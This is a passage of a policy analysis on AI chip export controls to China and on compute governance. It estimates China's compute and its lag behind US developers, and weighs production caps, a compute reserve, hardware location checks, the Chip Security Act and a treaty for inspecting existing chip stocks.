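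Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. That would be about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each. It is four times worldwide spending on H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes Chinese data-centre revenue.

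Supporters of the controls explain most clearly why the H200 matters. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a sale that size would have more than doubled its stock. The H200s would still have been a generation behind, but that matters less to a buyer who could otherwise get only slower chips or none.

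China's use of import licences also suggests that Chinese companies do not consider the H200 obsolete. Parekh, citing New York Times reports, writes that Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, which it would hardly need to do if they did not want Nvidia's.

Still, money explains part of the dispute. Nvidia would lobby for $2.4 billion a quarter whether or not the chips made a strategic difference, and the tariff gave the US government a share. The H200s were also newly made, so a control on new production would cover them. The dispute is good evidence that an old design can still be valuable, but weaker evidence about old chips that have already been running for years.

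### China's share of the world's compute

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The controls probably caused a good part of China's shortfall in AI chips, but nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. Its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. With so much less revenue, they might have bought far fewer chips even in a free market.

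China has kept adding AI chips since the export controls began. At the end of 2022, just after the first controls, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips worldwide amounted to roughly 860,000 H100-equivalents. Three years later China had 2 million, so even if it had owned every one of those Nvidia chips, more than half of its stock must have arrived since. A country that could add no chips at all, rather than a restricted number, would have fallen much further behind.

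The gap between the largest data centres is wider still. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of an estimated 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, based this estimate on satellite images. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then assumed each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

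Another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that site at 123,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

These sites are small compared with Colossus 2, but they are large enough for major training runs. Horinger could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six months if its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. Colossus 2 would need less than two weeks.

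### What Chinese models were trained on

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained on stockpiled chips. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s for about two months, more than a year after the United States banned their sale to China. V3 became the basis of DeepSeek R1, the model in the benchmarks discussed earlier.

However, the H800s calculated as fast as the H100, which was still the standard chip in American data centres when V3 came out. DeepSeek's success shows that stockpiled chips can still be competitive a year after a ban, but it doesn't show that a developer can compete on hardware two generations behind.

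More recent Chinese models have relied on newer chips in other countries. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the model on which Hopper chips performed so badly, in the summer of 2026. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came from data centres outside China, and that this access was vital to the training. Chinese developers could also rent Blackwell chips abroad until November. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

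Some developers have begun to train models on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes this as a recent step, taken after the chips had run popular models successfully. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. The chips surely provided enough computing power, since DeepSeek trained V3 on a twenty-fourth as many. Getting so many chips to work together with immature software is harder.

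Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they can't. DeepSeek seems to be making the same choice. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and does not currently plan to train on them.

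A chip usually starts in training and moves to lighter work as it ages. DeepSeek could reverse this order if Huawei's new chips take over answering users, leaving its older Nvidia chips for training. Those Nvidia chips would then stay in frontier use longer in China than elsewhere, although DeepSeek hasn't published how it divides the work.

### How far Chinese models lag

The best Chinese models are less than a year behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led all open-weight models on an index of cyber skills in October 2026, with a score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Parekh describes internal discussions that month in which DeepSeek researchers estimated the general gap at about three to six months.

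Critics of the controls can take this as a sign that they hardly work. But a short lag is about what one should expect even from a severe shortage of compute, because the frontier moves so fast. Fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs and a threefold gain from better algorithms, the low end of Barnett's range, together raise effective training compute by a factor of 15 a year. A developer with the same methods but a fraction 1/R of the leader's compute would therefore trail by:

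lag in years = ln(R) / ln(15)

The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China, which implies a lag of just under nine months. At the high end of Barnett's range, where algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, the implied lag is only four months. National shares only roughly indicate how much compute individual developers can use, so the close match with the observed lag may be partly coincidence.

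By the same arithmetic, a developer with H100s would trail a developer with the same number of Blackwell chips, which are two and a half times as fast, by about four months at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. It could catch up by using two and a half times as many H100s, if it had the power to run them and the network to connect them. China's main problem has been getting enough good chips, more than the age of those chips.

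### Other routes to compute

Several things besides its own legal purchases have kept China close to the frontier, and renting computing power abroad may be the largest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, half of what China had at home at the end of 2025. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it came out three weeks before the new American rule.

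Epoch AI estimates that more than $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and that smuggled chips from all routes made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

China's domestic chip production adds less computing power than its publicity suggests. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye rate each one at 0.76 H100-equivalents, or about 690,000 in total. But in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei's output this year will be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei's chips to improve a good deal by 2030, but not enough to catch up.

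High-bandwidth memory is the main reason. Epoch AI expects that, without foreign supplies, Huawei will have one-eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia in 2028 and get one-ninth as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these would leave it with about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11%. Here the controls work further up the supply chain, keeping the memory and the best manufacturing equipment out of China.

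Chinese developers also benefit indirectly from American compute through distillation. They train their models on the answers of better ones, and so get some of the value of those models' training runs without paying for them. The researchers at DeepSeek thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed it much more aggressively since September.

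### Whether Chinese owners keep old chips longer

Scarcity keeps up the price of compute, so the retirement rule predicts that Chinese owners will run old chips longer than American owners will, and pay more for them. There seem to be no public records of when Chinese data centres retire their chips, and no reliable data on the chips' rental prices over time, so the evidence is indirect.

Demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home.

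Chinese buyers have also paid high prices for some kinds of computing. The arithmetic used in training cost them about three times as much on an H20 as on an H100. The H20 was much better value for running models, since the chip cost about half as much as an H100 and could read its memory slightly faster.

Chinese owners have another reason to keep old Nvidia chips, because replacing H100s with Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would give them less computing from the same power supply. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of computing equipment for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, while an actual H100 uses about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server. Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, needs only about a quarter more power than a 910C for the same arithmetic.

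China also has plenty of energy, which Cottier and Bye say Huawei is drawing on to build its data centres, so Chinese companies may not have to retire old chips to free up power for new ones. All the conditions for long chip lives are present, and Chinese companies are probably keeping their A100s longer than American companies do.

### Supporters and critics

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the restrictions. The British think tank argues that smuggling is widespread and enforcement weak, that AI now improves through better algorithms as well as computing power, and that spreading AI through the economy may matter more than having the best model. It also argues that Washington changes course too often for allies to plan. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses frontier models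 through the cloud.

The complaint that US export controls have been inconsistent is hard to dispute. In under two years, the United States blocked H20 sales to China, allowed them again, opened the way for H200 sales, and then restricted chips in five more countries. These changes gave companies repeated chances to stock up on chips.

Chatham House makes a weaker argument from DeepSeek, crediting the company's success to memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced chips. These methods saved compute, but DeepSeek used them on H800s. American developers could adopt the same published methods and run them on many more chips, so better algorithms don't necessarily close the gap.

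Supporters' strongest evidence is that China has about a seventh of America's compute and that its largest chipmaker is falling further behind Nvidia. This backs the claim that a government can control production by controlling a few suppliers. But the shortage seems to have given the United States a lead of only several months, and Chinese developers have reached each capability soon after the Americans did.

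The export restrictions on China provide little evidence about whether frontier work needs new chips. A fair test would require leading Chinese developers to depend on chips from before the controls, but the strongest of them have had H800s, rented Nvidia chips abroad, or both. Because they weren't confined to old chips, their success doesn't prove that old chips are good enough, and their lag can't be attributed to old chips.

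The next year may be more informative. If the November rule closes the rental route and Nvidia's halt continues, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips already in the country. If their lag still stayed under nine months through 2027, that would be strong evidence that they can keep up without a steady supply of the newest chips. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the crackdown on distillation, which began only two months before the rule, could also have caused it.

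## What production controls would do to the existing stock

The American rules on China restricted who could buy new chips, while the world kept making more of them. To control production itself, governments could stop it, cap it, or let it grow and attach conditions to every new chip. Today's chips would keep running in each case, but how long they matter would depend heavily on which control governments choose.

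### Three controls and one starting stock

If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and owners never retire a chip, the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. The stock a year ago was then 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's, and the past year's sales make up the other 60%. The actual share was about 62% for the year to September 2026.

If governments put conditions on new chips and sales keep growing, the stock after n years is 2.5^n. Today's chips still amount to 1, so the dilution formula gives their share:

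old share = 1 / 2.5^n

If governments instead cap output at last year's sales, the stock gains 0.6 every year:

old share = 1 / (1 + 0.6n)

Under a halt the stock gains nothing, and the old share stays at 100%.

| Control | Old share after one year | After two years | After three years | Whole stock after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on new chips, growth unchanged | 40% | 16% | 6% | 15.6 |
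| Cap at last year's sales | 63% | 45% | 36% | 2.8 |
| Halt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Without a cap on output, conditions on new chips would cover 60% of the world's AI compute after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. With a cap, they would cover only 64% after three years, because old chips would remain a larger share of the total. Covering 90% would take two and a half years without the cap and 15 years with it, or 30 years if governments capped output at half of last year's sales.

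Some chips would fail during those 15 years, but at a failure rate of 3% a year, the minimum for the Titan supercomputer, the wait for 90% coverage would only drop to about 12 years. A cap would also keep the price of compute up, which would give owners a reason to run old chips for longer.

A quota on the number of chips, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes, is looser than a quota on computing power because each chip can get faster. From the H100 to the GB300, 8-bit speed per chip rose 2.5-fold in three years. If that pace continued under a quota on chip numbers, old chips would provide 23% of the stock's computing power after three years, compared with 36% under a quota on computing power. Manufacturers would also have a strong incentive to join more pieces of silicon into each chip, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

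Buyers can also add to the uncontrolled stock before a cap begins. A year's notice would let that stock grow 2.5-fold even if nobody changed their plans. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips in advance, which would make the increase larger.

### A compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues discuss a simple yearly quota but warn that it would raise the price of compute, hurt the buyers who can least afford it, and discourage investment in factories. If governments later wanted more chips, new factories would take years to build. A quota also wouldn't let a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

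Their alternative is a compute reserve, run by one government or several. The reserve would buy most or all cutting-edge chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out time on them at whatever pace it thought safe. It might review the evidence every six months. If AI was moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it could fill half of each order and hold back the rest until at least the next review. Chipmakers would still sell everything they made, so they would keep building factories.

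If the reserve kept holding back half of all new chips while output grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up 57% of the compute on the market after one year, 28% after two and 12% after three. These shares fall between those under the cap and those under unrestricted growth. The chips held back would also be in known locations, which is useful if governments later want to inspect them.

Sastry and colleagues say the reserve would slow AI progress but not "roll back" any of it. Total compute would still rise, owners would keep full use of the chips they already had, and researchers would keep improving their algorithms. The reserve is a good way to gain time, but a government that already considers the existing stock dangerous would need another measure.

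Chips held in the reserve would lose value while they wait. With compute per dollar improving by 49% a year, the price of equivalent new hardware falls by 18% in six months. Buyers spent nearly $48 billion on GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of 2025, and holding back half of those chips for six months would have cost about $4 billion in lost value. The reserve could recover some of that by renting the chips out for graphics or low-risk AI work, and holding them back would also create a shortage that supports their price.

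### Conditions built into new chips

By the numbers, conditions on new chips are the most promising of the three controls, but they can start to affect the stock only when the first chip with the necessary features ships. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments and cloud companies can already use export controls, billing records and physical inspections. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are among the least developed.

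That paper estimates that such a meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, which is a serious problem at present growth rates. The uncontrolled stock would grow about 4-fold in 18 months and 39-fold in four years, if sales could keep growing that long. After another four years, new chips would make up 97% of the stock, but the remaining uncontrolled 3% would still have 4 to 39 times the computing power of all the AI chips in the world today.

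A cheaper location check could be ready much sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

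Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring such checks. The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling to China, passed its House committee by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill.

An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The rule would also cover chips that are re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An old chip could therefore come under the rule if it changed hands abroad, but not if it stayed in place with the same owner. Chips in American data centres would be exempt, so the amendment could greatly reduce smuggling without affecting most of the world's existing stock.

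The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip's design. The Senate version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and the House committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. This flexibility makes it easier to cover old chips, but it could also produce weak rules. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection, and recommends that inspectors arrive at random or with very short notice. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal background.

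Accounts from the chip industry conflict on whether the bill's tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's actions partly support Foster's account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company announced software in December 2025 that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported that Nvidia would make tracking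 mandatory for certain foreign customers.

### Whether old chips can be retrofitted

Most of the existing stock could probably run a location check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 has secure hardware that could sign the replies to such a check. Hopper and the newer Blackwell chips provided about 95% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by September 2025. The A100 and V100 came out before Nvidia added this hardware, but they account for little of the total.

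The harder problem is getting owners of existing chips to install a location check. Barnett proposes that the next generation of chips should stop working unless their location can be verified. H100s already work without this check, and a smuggler can decline the update that would add it. A government could bundle the check with security fixes that owners want, but this would mostly reach honest owners, who might have declared their chips anyway.

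Usage checks are even harder to add. The H100 has counters that record its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the firmware may be able to falsify them. A more secure design by the researcher James Petrie would scatter about 10,000 small blocks across a chip, each shutting down part of it unless the authorities renew a licence. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100-sized chip, but nobody can add them to a chip that has left the factory.

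Both papers that consider retrofitting in detail conclude that governments have to find the chips first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends closely tracking H100 resales and offering tax breaks to universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think governments could retrofit old chips in one to two years, but only if they were already tracking the chips, and only after two to five years of research into secure mechanisms.

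Controls on new chips could still give governments some influence over old ones. A company that needs new chips every year has a good reason to declare its existing ones if it must do so to buy more. This works best on frontier developers, whose demand is growing fastest. The incentive lasts only while there are new chips to sell, so a halt to production would remove it. A declaration requirement would also have no effect on a group that already has all the chips it needs.

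### Bringing existing chips under inspection

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, designed their proposed agreement around the existing stock. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models, although owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger data centres.

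In their proposal, Scher and colleagues respond to the argument that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones by saying that risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total. This is right for an agreement meant to stop anyone anywhere from training a dangerous model.

Their timetable starts with the biggest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the most dangerous to miss.

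| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities should have found every cluster this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines roughly match the time an owner would need to break the limit. The search would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower tips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The treaty text nevertheless requires countries to register every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days, which is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' own two-year timetable.

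Smuggled chips would be a particular difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough to pass the limit in three hours if someone could gather them in one place. Under their agreement, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

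Inspectors would track new chips from the memory and processor factories to the final data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also limit yearly output to what was needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. If tracking failed altogether, the fallback would be a ban on making AI chips.

An output limit that tight would prevent almost all dilution, so it makes sense that Scher and colleagues pair it with a search for existing chips. But they rely on obsolescence in one place. They would approve sales of chips between members more readily than sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because a chip's life is "typically only a few years". That probably understates how long chips last now, and members short of new chips would keep old ones even longer. Treating chips and equipment differently is still reasonable, since a country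 that left the agreement with a factory could go on making chips.

The main obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't currently want such an agreement, which would require rivals to inspect each other's data centres, possibly including military ones. Tracking new chips at a few factories looks easy by comparison, which helps explain why so many other proposals cover only new chips.

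### Better algorithms on the same chips

AI capabilities would keep advancing even if chip production stopped completely, because algorithms would keep improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the low end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60, an unchanged stock of chips could after three years do work that would have taken 27 times as many chips with the original algorithms (3 × 3 × 3).

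Training Grok 4 on a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take four years today, which would make the project almost pointless. After three years of progress at the lowest estimate, threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 54 days. At the highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, it would take about ten minutes, which is implausible enough to cast doubt on that rate lasting several years. But even the lowest estimate would make the project feasible.

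Because of the same trend, inspectors would have to lower the size of cluster they looked for by a factor of three each year to keep the same level of safety. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single chip after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as large training runs. They call this regrettable but necessary.

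A research ban might be even harder to enforce than a chip ban. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to interview regularly. Barnett notes that interviews would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Hidden owners could also pool their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although these methods may not work for frontier models.

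Limits on production might slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they would probably find improvements more slowly with a fixed stock than with one that grew 2.5-fold a year. Nobody knows how much more slowly. The threefold rate comes from a period when compute was growing fast, so the 27-fold gain may be an overestimate if production halted.

Algorithmic progress is a strong reason not to rely on production controls alone, but the controls are still worth having. If sales kept growing at the present rate, the world's stock of chips would be 15.6 times as large after three years and, with better algorithms, could do 422 times as much work as today's stock does now. It could do 76 times as much under the cap and 27 times as much under a halt.

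### Staying ahead or staying below a limit

The best control for keeping a rival behind the frontier differs from the best one for keeping everyone, including the government's own companies, below a fixed level of danger.

In one example, two countries start with equal chip stocks and use the same algorithms, which improve threefold a year. One gets no more chips. After three years, its stock can do 27 times as much as at the start. The other keeps buying chips, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Its effective compute therefore rises 7.5-fold a year and reaches the 27-fold level after 1.6 years, which gives it a lead of about 16 months. If a cap held its annual purchases at their level in the year before the start, its lead would be only nine months. If production stopped for both countries, neither would gain a lead.

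The ranking reverses if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level, for example when the world's stock of chips can do 100 times as much as today, counting gains from better algorithms.

| Control | Lead after three years over a rival that gets no new chips | Time until the world reaches 100 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on new chips, growth unchanged | 16 months | 2.3 years |
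| Cap at last year's sales | 9 months | 3.2 years |
| Halt | none | 4.2 years |

The control that gives the largest lead also brings the danger level soonest. A halt to chip production delays that level by almost two years, which could be valuable time for safety research, but the old chips eventually reach it anyway. If algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, the delay would be only two and a half months.

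The table is based on the assumption that the conditions don't affect how people use the chips. With effective usage checks, a government could allow rapid growth and still block dangerous training on the new chips. Only the old stock would then be uncontrolled, and the world would be no safer from it than under a halt. In all three cases, today's chips can do 27 times as much after three years as they can now.

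Obsolescence in the stricter sense also does more to hold back a rival than to prevent danger. Old chips run very large models poorly, which would hurt the rival's companies in the market, but someone secretly training one dangerous model could work around that weakness.

The problem becomes much worse once a dangerous model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s uninspected, and a cluster that size has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold such a model. A production control can't help at that point, because millions of old chips would be enough to run many thousands of copies.

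### Whether production policy acts too slowly

Some critics think production policy will have little effect on either aim, whether powerful AI arrives soon or slowly. If it arrives within a few years, the chips that matter will come from factories that already exist or are under construction. If it arrives slowly, rivals will have time to build their own chip industries, and the countries that gain most may be those that use AI well, whoever makes the chips. Critics also argue that chips tend to go where they earn the most, so a ban works like a tax, raising the price for the excluded country without stopping the flow.

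The first part of this argument is convincing for new factories. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there in volume. But a rule about who may buy finished chips can take effect much faster. Defenders of export controls expect restrictions on chips to affect a country's AI models within about two years, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment to do so within about five. They also argue that powerful AI could easily arrive at some point between very soon and very late.

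Fast growth in sales supports the defenders. At 2.5-fold annual growth, 84% of the computing power in use two years from now hasn't been made yet, so controls can still influence where most of it goes. The critics have a stronger case against conditions that require new hardware. If a secure meter takes four years to develop and another four to spread, it could easily arrive after the period when governments most wanted it. Location checks in software and better sales records are less ambitious, but governments could have them in time.

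Defenders also reply that controls can be useful without being complete. Sanctions on Russian oil did not stop the trade, but they forced Russia to sell at a discount. Similarly, a country with ten times as much compute as its rival could run ten times as many AI agents, even if their models were equally good. This is a good argument when the aim is to stay ahead, because hindering the rival is enough. It doesn't work when the aim is to keep others below a fixed danger level, because the few chips that get through may be enough to reach it.
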